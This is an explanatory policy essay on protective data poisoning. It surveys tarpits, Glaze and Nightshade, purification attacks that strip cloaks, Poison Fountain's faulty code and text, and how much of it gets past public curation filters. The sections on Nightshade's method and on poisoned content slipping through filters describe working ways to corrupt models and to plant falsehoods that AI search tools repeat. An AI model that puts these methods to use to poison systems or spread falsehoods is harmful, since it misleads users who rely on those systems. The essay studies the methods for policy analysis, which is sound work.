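# Should creators be allowed to poison AI training data?

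## What creators do to their data and what a rule would have to decide

Protective poisoning means altering one's own published work so that an AI model trained on it without permission learns something wrong. An illustrator might change a drawing's pixels in ways that people hardly notice but that mislead image software. A website owner might give subtly broken code to the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Both are reacting to how companies build generative AI, which produces text, pictures and code. The companies train it largely on material that other people put on the web, and they often do not ask first.

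Creators can respond to AI companies' use of their work in several ways, most of them much milder than poisoning. These responses act at different points on the way from a web page to a chatbot's answer, so this section describes that route first.

### From web page to model

Developers collect web pages with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many also take pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive. It holds more than 250 billion pages spanning 17 years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (May 2025). Scraped collections like this made up 82% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers also license material and use what their own customers type, and some have downloaded whole books from pirate libraries. Web data is usually called "publicly available", which, as the Copyright Office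 points out, may mean only that it was on the internet.

The next step is curation, in which developers filter, clean and de-duplicate a raw crawl to make a dataset. A poisoned file has to get through this step before it can affect a model. Web pages are full of menus, "read more" links and like counters, and many are spam or copies of other pages. For text, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), software usually extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality and removes near-duplicates. The makers of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned pictures, discarded about 90% of some 50 billion image-text pairs, including tiny images and pictures that did not match their captions. Developers then mix several datasets and often give extra weight to the ones they value, such as Wikipedia.

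The curated data goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A new model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training software has the model predict each word or piece of a word in a passage from what came before, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. In the U.S. Copyright Office's example, from *Pride and Prejudice*, training makes the model more likely to predict "people" after "there are few". Over an enormous number of passages, the model learns grammar and facts, but it also learns errors from pages that contain them, because no step checks whether a sentence is true.

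Later rounds of training use smaller, more carefully chosen data, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Outsiders can run such rounds too if a company publishes its model's weights. This matters to artists because someone can train a finished image model further on one illustrator's portfolio to make it imitate that illustrator.

People often confuse retrieval with training. Many chatbots and search engines look up web pages when someone asks a question and summarise what they find, so a false page can lead to a false answer without any training. In June 2026 the AI assistant of the search engine DuckDuckGo told people that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that posts absurd news in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. The answer cited a fake news article,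 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*.

*Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes a journalist's account of an even simpler case. The journalist spent 20 minutes on a web page that ranked its author first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, and within 24 hours leading chatbots were repeating the claim. The chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up, because developers do not retrain their models overnight. Schneier nevertheless calls this poisoned training data, and the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) uses the same label in its title. The difference between retrieval and training matters for policy because a company can fix a retrieval error by dropping the page (DuckDuckGo's assistant soon stopped repeating the false death story), while an error in the weights stays until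 someone finds it and trains it out.

### From opting out to planting lies

The mildest thing a creator can do is withhold data. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, a 2026 post on collective action by users, recommends switching off the "help train AI" setting in chatbots and perhaps publishing less on the open web. When many people withhold, delete or block data together, this is called a data strike. Withholding is lawful and doesn't directly harm anyone's model, but it can hurt the creator. A paywall or log-in page keeps many scrapers out but also limits the audience, as Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* notes. An illustrator who gets commissions because strangers see her pictures cannot easily hide them.

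Blocking is meant to keep AI crawlers out while leaving a site open to people. The oldest method is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. It is an opt-out signal, a notice that a work may not be used in some way, and a crawler's operator can ignore it. Companies such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can refuse the crawler's request. Zhang and colleagues report that by July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers.

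Cloaking goes further because it changes the work itself. Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago, alters an image almost invisibly so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style, such as something like cubism instead of the artist's bubbly cartoon style. Glaze is meant to protect one artist, and the model can draw everything else as before.

A tarpit targets the crawler and leaves the work unchanged. Nepenthes, the best-known example, generates an endless series of pages that link to one another, so a crawler that enters wastes time and bandwidth.

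Nightshade, from the same Chicago group as Glaze, is a poisoning tool in the strict sense. It alters an artist's pictures so that a model trained on enough of them confuses basic concepts and draws a dog when someone wants a cat. Poison Fountain, a service for text and code, generates plausible but faulty documents for website owners to pass to crawlers. It fits the definition of protective poisoning only loosely, because the owner controls the site but the bad text comes from someone else and was never part of the owner's work.

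The most extreme practice is planting falsehoods on other people's websites. Members of r/poisonai do this on Reddit, though in a group whose name makes the joke obvious. Reddit told AdNews, in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), that it had taken no action because the content was "clearly satire". 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes firms that sell brand placements on Reddit to change what AI search tools answer. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective. A rule against misleading AI systems through other people's websites would also apply to many marketers.

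Security specialists have a distinction that cuts across this range. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates attacks on availability, which disrupt timely and reliable access to a system, from attacks on integrity, which make the system perform wrongly in the way the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues apply this to web tools. Tarpits attack availability, because they use up a crawler's resources, and poisoning services attack integrity, because they aim to make the model wrong. (NIST also counts some data poisoning as an availability attack, if it makes a model useless to everyone. The narrower usage is handier for web crawling.)

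A tarpit first harms whoever runs the crawler, whereas an attack that makes a model wrong can mislead users who have never scraped anything. This distinction describes the attacks' aims better than their effects, since a tarpit's gibberish can also end up in a dataset. Glaze is hard to classify because a model does learn something false from a Glazed picture, but only about the artist's style.

### A short history

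Researchers proposed the data strike in 2019, before ChatGPT, as a way for the public to press technology companies whose products depend on user data. The image tools began with requests from artists. In 2022 artists started writing to Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, two Chicago computer scientists who had built a tool against facial recognition, to ask whether it could protect their style from image generators. It could not, so the two developed Glaze, released in March 2023, and Nightshade, released in January 2024. Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in five days. One early user, the illustrator Mignon Zakuga, told Scientific American that would-be clients had left her waiting list and used AI images instead, often ones resembling her own work.

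Tarpits arrived in January 2025 with Nepenthes and a similar tool, Iocaine. Poison Fountain came about a year later; Zhang and colleagues date it to December 2025, and Futurism to early January 2026. On their website, the people behind it call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", a motive that doesn't depend on anyone's work having been copied. The group r/poisonai dates from January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August. Within three years the tools went from hiding one artist's style to open sabotage, and a policy written with Zakuga in mind might not suit the people behind Poison Fountain.

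### How common each response is

The best evidence on this comes from Reddit. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 communities, dated between November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to oppose, defend or argue about AI, and four discuss AI in general. The researchers searched the posts for 46 known tools and actions, then had a language model read the 23,913 hits and keep those that proposed, shared, asked about or seriously discussed a concrete step against AI. That left 3,312 posts, which they call actions. (On a sample, the model's decisions matched human coders' closely, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.)

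Data poisoning accounts for 151 of the 3,312, or 4.6%, and tarpits for 64. Of the 151, 59 come from a single community devoted to Poison Fountain, and the service's developer wrote more than half of that community's posts. Without that community, data poisoning accounts for 92, or 2.8%.

The researchers also counted how often these posts name particular tools:

| Response | Tools named most often | Mentions in communities about the AI conflict | Mentions in general AI communities |
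|---|---|---|---|
| Image cloaking | Nightshade, Glaze | 887 | 66 |
| Detecting AI output | GPTZero, Turnitin | 81 | 837 |
| Blocking crawlers | robots.txt, Cloudflare | 58 | 82 |
| Boycott or moving elsewhere | Cara, QuitGPT | 75 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | Poison Fountain | 66 | 4 |
| Tarpits | Miasma, Nepenthes | 31 | 8 |
| Legal steps | Copyright takedown notices | 22 | 4 |
| Opting out | HaveIBeenTrained | 12 | 5 |

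The 4.6% figure probably understates poisoning in the sense that matters for a rule. Zhang and colleagues put most posts about Nightshade under image cloaking because it works by altering images, although its purpose is to damage the model. Nightshade appears 465 times in the posts, and counting all of those as poisoning would raise the share to as much as 19%. The total also includes hundreds of posts about software that detects AI-written text, many of them about schoolwork, which has little to do with training data. Without the general AI communities, where most of those posts appear, poisoning makes up about 7% of actions even with Nightshade excluded.

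Other features of the count have the opposite effect. It treats each post as an "action", but most posts about cloaking, poisoning and tarpits only discuss the tools. Of 465 whole threads the researchers examined about nine tools, 57 contained a claim that somebody had deployed one. The search also caught only an estimated 9% of opting out, because people who opt out seldom name a tool. The 25 communities searched did not include r/poisonai.

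After these corrections, the rough picture is that blocking and withholding are probably by far the most common responses, given Cloudflare's million customers, though they rarely come up in online arguments. Among tools that alter the work, image tools dominate. Poisoned text and code are a small part of the discussion and depend heavily on a few developers who run a shared service. A general ban on poisoning would therefore mostly affect artists who use Nightshade, unless its drafters deliberately targeted others.

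Zhang and colleagues found 14 posts criticising cloaking in communities that favour AI, and even among these, none objected in principle to artists using the tools. Six doubted that the tools work, and two said artists were free to use them. The sample is tiny, and nearly all the posts on these tools in such communities come from a single forum.

### Tolerate, restrict or ban

*Tolerating* protective poisoning means leaving it to existing law. A company that suffered damage could still sue under whatever rules already cover computer misuse or fraud, and might win. *Restricting* it means allowing it only under conditions, for example that people alter only their own work, or that the site carries a notice excluding crawlers. *Banning* it means prohibiting it even when nobody is harmed. A ban would need a definition that covers poisoning but excludes satire and ordinary factual errors, such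 as a blogger's mistake.

The choice need not be the same for every response. A legislature could tolerate cloaking, restrict Nightshade and ban planted falsehoods, say. Either way, someone deciding has to work through roughly these questions, starting with the factual ones:

1. Do the image tools work, and for how long? A tool that fails hardly needs banning, though artists may be relying on protection they do not have.
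2. Does poisoned text and code reach training sets, or does curation remove it first?
3. If it gets through, what does it do to the model, and who bears the harm: the company that scraped the page, or a stranger who relies on the answer?
4. How much does it cost a developer when creators withhold or alter their data? This determines their data leverage, the bargaining power that people have because a company's system depends on their data.
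5. What has in fact made AI companies pay or ask permission? If lawsuits and blocking do it without any poison, the case for tolerating poison as a bargaining tool is weaker.
6. What does the law already say, in the United States and then in the European Union and Britain, about technical self-help, meaning the use of technical means instead of a court to protect one's rights?
7. Can creators justify poisoning as self-defence or protest when some of the people it may hurt have done them no wrong?
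8. Which rule still gives sensible results for an illustrator with Nightshade, a blogger with a tarpit, and a programmer who publishes code with a deliberate flaw?

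## How image cloaking and image poisoning work, and how well they last

Most image generators are latent diffusion models, which learn from compressed versions of pictures rather than directly from pixels. An encoder first turns each training picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called its representation. The training software adds random noise to those numbers, and the model learns to remove it, using the picture's caption as a guide. To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step to fit the user's prompt, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Glaze and Nightshade both rely on the fact that a picture with a misleading representation teaches the model the wrong thing, however normal the picture looks to people.

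### One method, two aims

A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has nearly 800,000 colour values. Small changes to many of them can leave the picture looking the same and still add up to a large shift in its representation. Finding the right changes is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta)-E(t)\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x+\delta,\,x)<p$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels, and $E$ is the encoder. The target $t$ is a picture that the altered one should resemble to the model. The function $d$ estimates how different two pictures look to people, and $p$ is the most difference the artist will accept. The solution is the change within this limit that brings the picture's representation closest to the target's. A higher limit gives stronger protection but leaves more visible marks.

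In Glaze, the target is the same picture repainted in another style by separate software. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) designed Glaze to defend against someone who fine-tunes a finished model (trains it further) on one artist's pictures. At the time, a forger could do this with as few as 20 pictures, in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

The team judged success mainly by surveying 1,156 artists. Without protection, 77% said AI models mimicked artists' styles successfully or very successfully. With Glaze, 93% rated the protection successful, falling to 87% when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online work. The team also tried several ways of defeating its own cloak and reported that protection stayed above 85%, the result later researchers disputed most.

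Nightshade's target image has different content from the original. To poison the word "dog", it takes real photos of dogs, captioned as dogs, and shifts their representations towards those of cat pictures. Someone checking the dataset sees a dog with a correct caption, but the image trains the model to associate the word "dog" with cats. The attack in *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets the base model, so it is meant to affect everyone who asks for a dog, not just people copying one artist.

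Glaze is designed to stop a forger who trains on a few pictures, most of them cloaked, whereas Nightshade has to work when nearly all the training data is clean. When the team tried Glaze's technique as a poison, it took about 800 images to corrupt one concept, hardly better than giving pictures the wrong captions.

### Why a few images can be enough

Any one concept makes up only a small share of a large image dataset. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dog" appears in the captions of about 0.1% of the images and "fantasy" in 0.04%. A poisoner who wants to corrupt what a model learns about "dog" therefore only has to outweigh the dog pictures.

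Wrong captions alone can corrupt a model's concept of something if there are enough of them. About 1,000 pictures of cats labelled as dogs corrupted the concept of a dog more than 90% of the time, but ordinary filters catch such obvious mismatches. Nightshade needs far fewer images because they all push the model in the same direction. Its targets are typical, AI-generated pictures of one thing, and its captions concentrate on the poisoned word. Real dog photos vary in breed, pose, background and caption, so the adjustments they cause partly cancel out.

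Shan and colleagues tested poisoning on a small model they trained from scratch on a million images and on three large pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion XL, each updated with 100,000 new images. They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) and had software and 185 people judge the results. Fifty poisoned images made the models fail 70–80% of the time. Fewer than 100 were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL drew for a given word.

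That famous number depends on the size of the update. If dogs made up 0.1% of the 100,000 new images, the update held about 100 clean dog pictures, about as many as the poisoned ones. A model trained from scratch on a huge dataset is harder to poison. In the small model, the number of poisoned images needed was on average about 2% of the number of clean images related to the concept, and it grew in proportion. The large pretrained models had been trained on an average of 986,000 such images per concept. If the 2% ratio holds at that scale, which is uncertain, poisoning one concept would take around 20,000 images. Artists would have to agree on what to poison, and the paper suggests that content owners coordinate on shared terms.

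The damage spreads to related words because the model represents their meanings in similar ways. Otherwise a user could get round a poisoned "dog" by asking for a "big puppy". Shan and colleagues measured how often Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong thing for words at increasing distances from the poisoned one:

| Closeness to the poisoned word | Average number of concepts | Failures with 100 poisoned images | Failures with 300 |
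|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Very close | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| Close | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| Loosely related | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Distant | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The clean models also failed up to 8% of the time, so the poison had no measurable effect on distant words. The damage also spread by association. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, even when the prompt didn't mention fantasy.

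Poisoning many concepts at once degraded the whole model. With 100 poisoned images for each of 250 concepts, Stable Diffusion XL produced worse pictures than a model from 2017, and with 500 concepts its output approached random noise. But these tests used many poisoned images. The first used 25,000, which would be about a fifth of the update if it again included 100,000 clean ones.

### How researchers removed the cloaks

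The first tool built to strip Glaze came out within months. Cao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, noticed that a cloaked picture changes visibly when a diffusion model's encoder compresses it and the decoder rebuilds it, while a clean picture comes back nearly the same. Their software therefore adjusts the cloaked picture until it survives the round trip. With $D$ for the decoder and $x_g$ for the cloaked picture, it minimises

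$$\lVert (x_g+\delta)-D(E(x_g+\delta))\rVert^2$$

again under a limit on visible change. Researchers call this kind of cleaning purification.

The Glaze team tested the IMPRESS code and replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the original tests had used Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the models had already learned well. For two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the mimicry was full of flaws. The method also did badly on smooth, realistic painting, and it blurred pictures that had no cloak. These objections were fair, and they set a higher standard for later attacks.

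Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, removed much of the protection that cloaking provides. They tested Glaze, a similar cloaking tool called Mist, and Anti-DreamBooth, which is meant to prevent fake personal photos but also hinders style copying. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 pictures by each, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. Paid online workers then compared this model's images with those from a model trained on the same artists' unprotected work. Workers would prefer the images from the model trained on protected work about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

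When the researchers made no attempt to defeat Glaze but used a different standard fine-tuning program from the Glaze team's, people preferred the images generated from Glazed art over those from unprotected art 30% of the time. Their best attack, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then runs it through software that enlarges and cleans images. Because that software was trained on noisy pictures, it removes the noise and much of the cloak with it. This raised the typical preference rate above 40% for all three tools, and it worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). When a forger could pick the best of four methods for each picture, the advantage of unprotected art disappeared on average.

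Ten artists is a small sample, and choosing the best of four attempts gives the forger an advantage over a baseline with only one. Most of the judges were not artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Hönig and colleagues answer that lay people are potential buyers, so their judgement matters for an artist's income. That seems right for commissions, but less so for an artist's reputation among other artists.

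A second kind of attack uses a model trained to remove the cloak. Anyone can download Glaze, run it on thousands of pictures and train a model on the before-and-after pairs. *GLEAN* (Kim and Woo, 2024) did this with 100,000 AI-generated pictures, after noticing that Glaze leaves regular ripples in areas of flat colour. Its model predicts the cloak and subtracts it. When 20 volunteers compared imitations of Van Gogh, they picked those based on the original pictures 51% of the time, those based on the cleaned pictures 40%, and those based on the Glazed pictures 9%. The test covered only three historical artists, so the Glaze team's objection to *IMPRESS* could also be raised here. The cleaning also sometimes removed real features of a painting, such as wrinkles.

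*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) also used before-and-after pairs for detection. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), a network tries to reconstruct only the added pattern from a picture. If the reconstruction contains enough information, the software flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. In the test, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

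False alarms matter a great deal in large datasets. The filters the Nightshade team tried found fewer than half the poisoned images, even at settings that wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, and no company wants to throw away a tenth of its data. LightShed raises almost no false alarms, which solves this problem at least for versions of the poison it has learned from. The LightShed team shares its code only with researchers who ask for it, but others could presumably rebuild it from the published method.

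### What the 2026 tests add

Removing a cloak no longer takes special software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) prompted ordinary image models, including FLUX and GPT-4o, to clean up protected pictures. This worked against six kinds of protection, and more capable models generally did better, so AI progress is likely to weaken such cloaks.

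The only style cloak they tested was Mist, on 19 Van Gogh paintings. After they cleaned the images with FLUX, a classifier ranked Van Gogh's style among its top three guesses for 75% of the imitations, up from 1% before cleaning. But it ranked Van Gogh first for only 4%, and the Glaze team considers this type of classifier a poor measure of mimicry. The same paper found that LightShed failed to remove Mist properly, even in the version its makers had trained for Mist, so its near-perfect score on Nightshade doesn't carry over to every cloak. (Murtuza Jadliwala is an author of both papers.)

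Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 24 protections in *VOID* and gave a plausible explanation of why they fail. The encoder shrinks small changes to a picture, and the noise added in training hides much of what remains. The original content survives both steps far better than the cloak does, and the model is built to recover content from noise. Their own protection, also called VOID, tries to wreck the picture's representation rather than steer it toward a target, mainly by enlarging the encoder's own random error. On a common measure where higher scores mean worse imitations, it scored 365, compared with 113 for the best earlier protection. Qiu and colleagues report that it also resists purification, but similar claims were made for Glaze and Mist when they were new, so an attack by outsiders would be a better test.

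Newer image editors create another difficulty because they can place a person or object from a reference picture in a new scene without any fine-tuning. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) tested protections against this on FLUX.2, an editor that anyone can download. When asked to place a subject in a new scene, the editor succeeded with 83% of unprotected pictures and 6% of those protected by VETO. Two older methods did about as well, but caused at least three times as much visible distortion. VETO needs access to the inner workings of the editor it defends against, which companies with closed models don't publish. The paper left out tools like Glaze because they interfere with learning, and the editor doesn't learn anything new when it copies from a reference picture.

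In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six cloaking methods (not including Glaze, Mist or Nightshade) to 300 artworks and trained a separate imitator on each. They counted an artwork as protected if about half the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. After noisy upscaling, the best single method at its strongest setting still protected 47% to 55% of the artworks, depending on the measure.

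So the cloaks still gave some protection in this test, but a forger could get usable results. Even with an artwork that only just passes, about half the imitations are good enough, and the forger can easily generate more. Kang and colleagues tested older Stable Diffusion models and say it is an open question whether their findings hold for cloaks designed for newer types of model such as Flux and Qwen-Image.

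### Effects outside the laboratory

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on their own copies of open models. Their results show how many poisoned images it takes to corrupt a model, but not whether any company has trained a model on that many.

Glaze and Nightshade together had almost nine million downloads by mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers worked on LightShed, but download figures don't show whether Nightshade has damaged any commercial model. People who download the tools may never publish a picture altered with them, and those who do may each poison a different word. The poisoned pictures must also get past whatever filters a company uses. The Nightshade team told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about its work before publication, so those companies had early warning. If a commercial model did start drawing dogs incorrectly, outsiders would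 struggle to trace the fault to Nightshade without access to the training data.

Anyone who wants to ban Nightshade because it damages commercial models should have to produce an example of a commercial model it has damaged. The laboratory results do show a real risk to small developers who update a model on unfiltered web images, since 100 poisoned pictures have a much larger effect on that kind of update.

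### What defenders of the tools reply

Developers can respond to attacks by updating their tools. Hönig and colleagues sent the Glaze team their results before publication, and the team changed Glaze to resist their attack in version 2.1. In a note on its website, the team accepted that the attackers' own code produced better images than its first attempt to reproduce the attack, but said that version 2.1 gave stronger protection and that results varied a lot between styles. Kim and Woo then trained GLEAN on version 2.1. Version 2.2, the current release listed on the Glaze site, adds support for new graphics cards.

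Updating a protection tool doesn't protect old copies of pictures that are already online. An artist can replace a file on her own site, but a forger may have saved the old version or can find it in a web archive. Because the artist has to choose her protection first, the forger can wait for a better attack. Hönig and colleagues consider this a flaw in the whole approach, and the record since 2023 supports their view.

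However, the flaw hurts Glaze more than Nightshade. Glaze must keep working for as long as anyone might want to copy the artist, while a Nightshade image only has to get into one important training run. A detector invented later can't repair a model that has already learned to draw dogs wrongly, so the developer must retrain the model or go back to an older version. In the Nightshade tests, a model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean images.

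Defenders also argue that countermeasures are expensive, which is truer for companies than for individual forgers. A forger can easily clean 18 pictures, but a company with billions must check every one, including the great majority that nobody has altered. Shan and colleagues hope that this expense will encourage companies to license pictures instead. They argue that even perfect detection would suit many artists, because a company that finds and discards Nightshade images has in effect obeyed a "do not train" label.

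LightShed weakens that argument because it can clean an image as well as flag it, so a company could keep the picture and ignore the artist's wishes. The Glaze team asks whether US copyright law forbids this. As a label, a cloak is worse than a plain machine-readable notice, which doesn't degrade the image or harm any model. The cloak's only advantage is that ignoring it carries some risk.

The most serious criticism, made by Hönig and colleagues, is that artists who trust a broken tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept back, leaving them worse off than with no tool. The harm depends on what an artist would have done without the tool. In the Glaze survey, over 95% of artists posted work online, and 53% of those had cut back or expected to because of AI mimicry. More than half of that 53% thought cutting back would significantly hurt their careers.

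An illustrator who has to post her work anyway loses only some time and image quality by adding a weak cloak, and it may deter a lazy forger. The Glaze team says the law could take years to catch up, and its case for acting before then makes sense for her. The criticism applies to an illustrator who would have withheld her best pictures but now publishes them because she believes they are safe. Hönig and colleagues did not measure how many artists do this.

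Better information would help both illustrators more than a ban on the tools. Hönig and colleagues complained that artists had no way to check how vulnerable their work was. Software by Kang and colleagues now partly addresses this by estimating, before an artist posts a picture, whether any of the available cloaks is likely to survive purification. When the purification method was noisy upscaling, 33% of the pictures it warned about passed on one measure of style, compared with 74% of the others. A rule that allows cloaking could require tool makers to give such warnings and to say plainly which attacks defeat their current version.

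## Whether poisoned text and code reach training sets

Glaze and Nightshade alter existing pictures, while the tools for text and code generate new pages and serve them to crawlers. Those pages can affect a model only if they get through collection and curation. Reddit users disagree about whether they do, and each side is right about some of the tools. Zhang and colleagues counted 11 threads in which users said the output gets past developers' filters and 16 in which users expected the filters to remove it.

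### The tools and who runs them

A programmer using the name Aaron B released Nepenthes after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025). The tool's endless linked pages look like ordinary files that never change, and they load slowly on purpose, according to its website, which OSnews quotes.

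Owners can also add "Markov-babble" to the pages. A Markov generator counts which words tend to follow which in a source text, then writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The result often sounds like English for half a sentence but makes no sense as a whole. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron said that bots had hit his pages millions of times, and he told Ars Technica that of the major crawlers only OpenAI's had escaped. Both claims rest on his own server logs.

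Gergely Nagy, a Hungarian programmer, wrote Iocaine soon after seeing Nepenthes. The first version only generated garbage and did not try to slow crawlers down. Iocaine 3.5.1 also lets the site owner decide how to treat each request, so that suspected bots go into the maze and everyone else gets the real site.

Nagy at first refused the bots by returning error messages, but he told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that some crawlers came back in disguise. The maze also helps him recognise them, because a later visitor who requests one of its invented addresses must have got it from a crawler. Cloudflare likewise says that blocking alerts a scraper's operator, who then changes tactics. If Nagy and Cloudflare are right, advising website owners to block crawlers instead of deceiving them is less useful than it seems.

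The maze didn't solve Nagy's problem, though. In January 2025 he told Ars Technica that Iocaine had cut bot traffic by about 94%, but a year later he said trapped bots made up 99% of the requests his server was handling. One wave of about 4,000 requests a second took him offline for a few hours. He reduced the load by cutting those connections without serving anything.

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a milder version, an optional feature that shows suspected scrapers hidden links to pages written by a language model. The company says it doesn't want to spread misinformation, so the content is "real and related to scientific facts" but irrelevant to the site. The announcement mentions removing security holes from the pages but doesn't mention checking their facts, and language models make mistakes, so some of the pages probably contain errors.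 But by Cloudflare's own account, the pages aren't meant to teach a model anything false, so AI Labyrinth falls outside the definition of protective poisoning.

Poison Fountain is designed to mislead. It generates a new document each time a participating website forwards a crawler's request. Most of its text looks like technical documentation, and some looks like news. One item reports a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. One of its programs has two branches swapped, so it records "nothing" whenever there is something to record.

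Accounts differ on who runs the service. Futurism, citing The Register, writes that its operators work for major US AI companies, but this claim comes from one unnamed insider. Zhang and colleagues refer to a single developer, who announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Each version took effect at the source without any action by the website owners. An owner who signs up therefore doesn't control what the site will later give crawlers, and could not promise a regulator that the content will stay harmless.

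### From a website to a public archive

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or keep, so Zhang and colleagues looked in Common Crawl instead. Common Crawl publishes an index and the pages it stores, and several public training sets are built from those pages.

They began with 173 web addresses, mostly from Reddit discussions, and narrowed these to eight that community members had disclosed as serving generated content. They then downloaded every page from those addresses that Common Crawl had stored between January and June 2026. The archive held tool output from three of the eight, 564 distinct documents in total. The Nepenthes maze produced 495 of them, a blogger's homemade tarpit 55, and Poison Fountain 14.

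Another 4,353 documents came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The researchers left these out of the total because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites. If these documents are like the Iocaine pages the researchers tested, the most permissive public filter would keep about 165 of them, and the other public filters would keep none.

All three sources in the main count belonged to the people who made the tools, which limits what we can infer from the count about ordinary users. A tool's home page attracts links from news sites and forums, which help crawlers find it. The one independent Poison Fountain site among the eight had no record in Common Crawl. But the search could not find owners who use a tool without saying so, and Aaron told Ars Technica that most Nepenthes users were keeping quiet.

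Two of the sites don't use robots.txt to keep crawlers out of their tarpits, even though the makers present tarpits as a punishment for crawlers that ignore the file. The Nepenthes site's robots.txt excludes only its download folders and leaves the maze open. Poison Fountain returns generated content for every address, including robots.txt, so a crawler that requests the file gets poisoned content instead of rules. A law that allowed poisoning only behind a clear no-crawling notice could protect a blogger who puts the notice up first, but not either site as Zhang and colleagues found it.

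The researchers also tested how well a tarpit holds a crawler by running a copy of Iocaine on their own machine. Their crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it found more than four new addresses for every page it requested, and it still had 5,053 left to visit when it reached the researchers' cap of 1,500 requests. A crawler leaves a tarpit only when it hits a limit set by its operator. Commenters on the forum Hacker News told Aaron that avoiding tarpits is elementary.

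### What the public filters let through

Curation can remove an archived page before it reaches a training set. To see what it removes, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, generated thousands more with Nepenthes and Iocaine, and ran them all through rebuilt versions of four public curation pipelines, three for text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and one for code (StarCoder2).

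Three researchers read 322 Poison Fountain documents to check whether the poison was as bad as its maker says. They looked for false facts, nonexistent programming functions, misuse of real ones, and broken logic. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text, so about a third of the documents had no defect they could find. Their agreement was almost perfect, at 0.92 out of 1. But programmers publish plenty of bugs by accident, and the researchers did not audit ordinary code for comparison, so the 66.5% overstates how much worse Poison Fountain's code is than the code models learn from anyway.

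StarCoder2 kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Filtering didn't improve what was left, either: 65.2% of the audited documents that passed were defective. For text, the results depended heavily on the pipeline:

| Share of documents kept | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
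| Nepenthes, babble from old books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, babble from web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb kept a smaller share of Poison Fountain text than of ordinary English web pages, while C4 kept about the same share of each. Among ordinary pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. Both pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain text than of the full unfiltered web sample, because most pages in that sample are not in English and the pipelines select for English. Most of the poisoned text that the pipelines removed broke a rule about surface features of the text, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often, so neither pipeline's result comes from detecting the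 errors.

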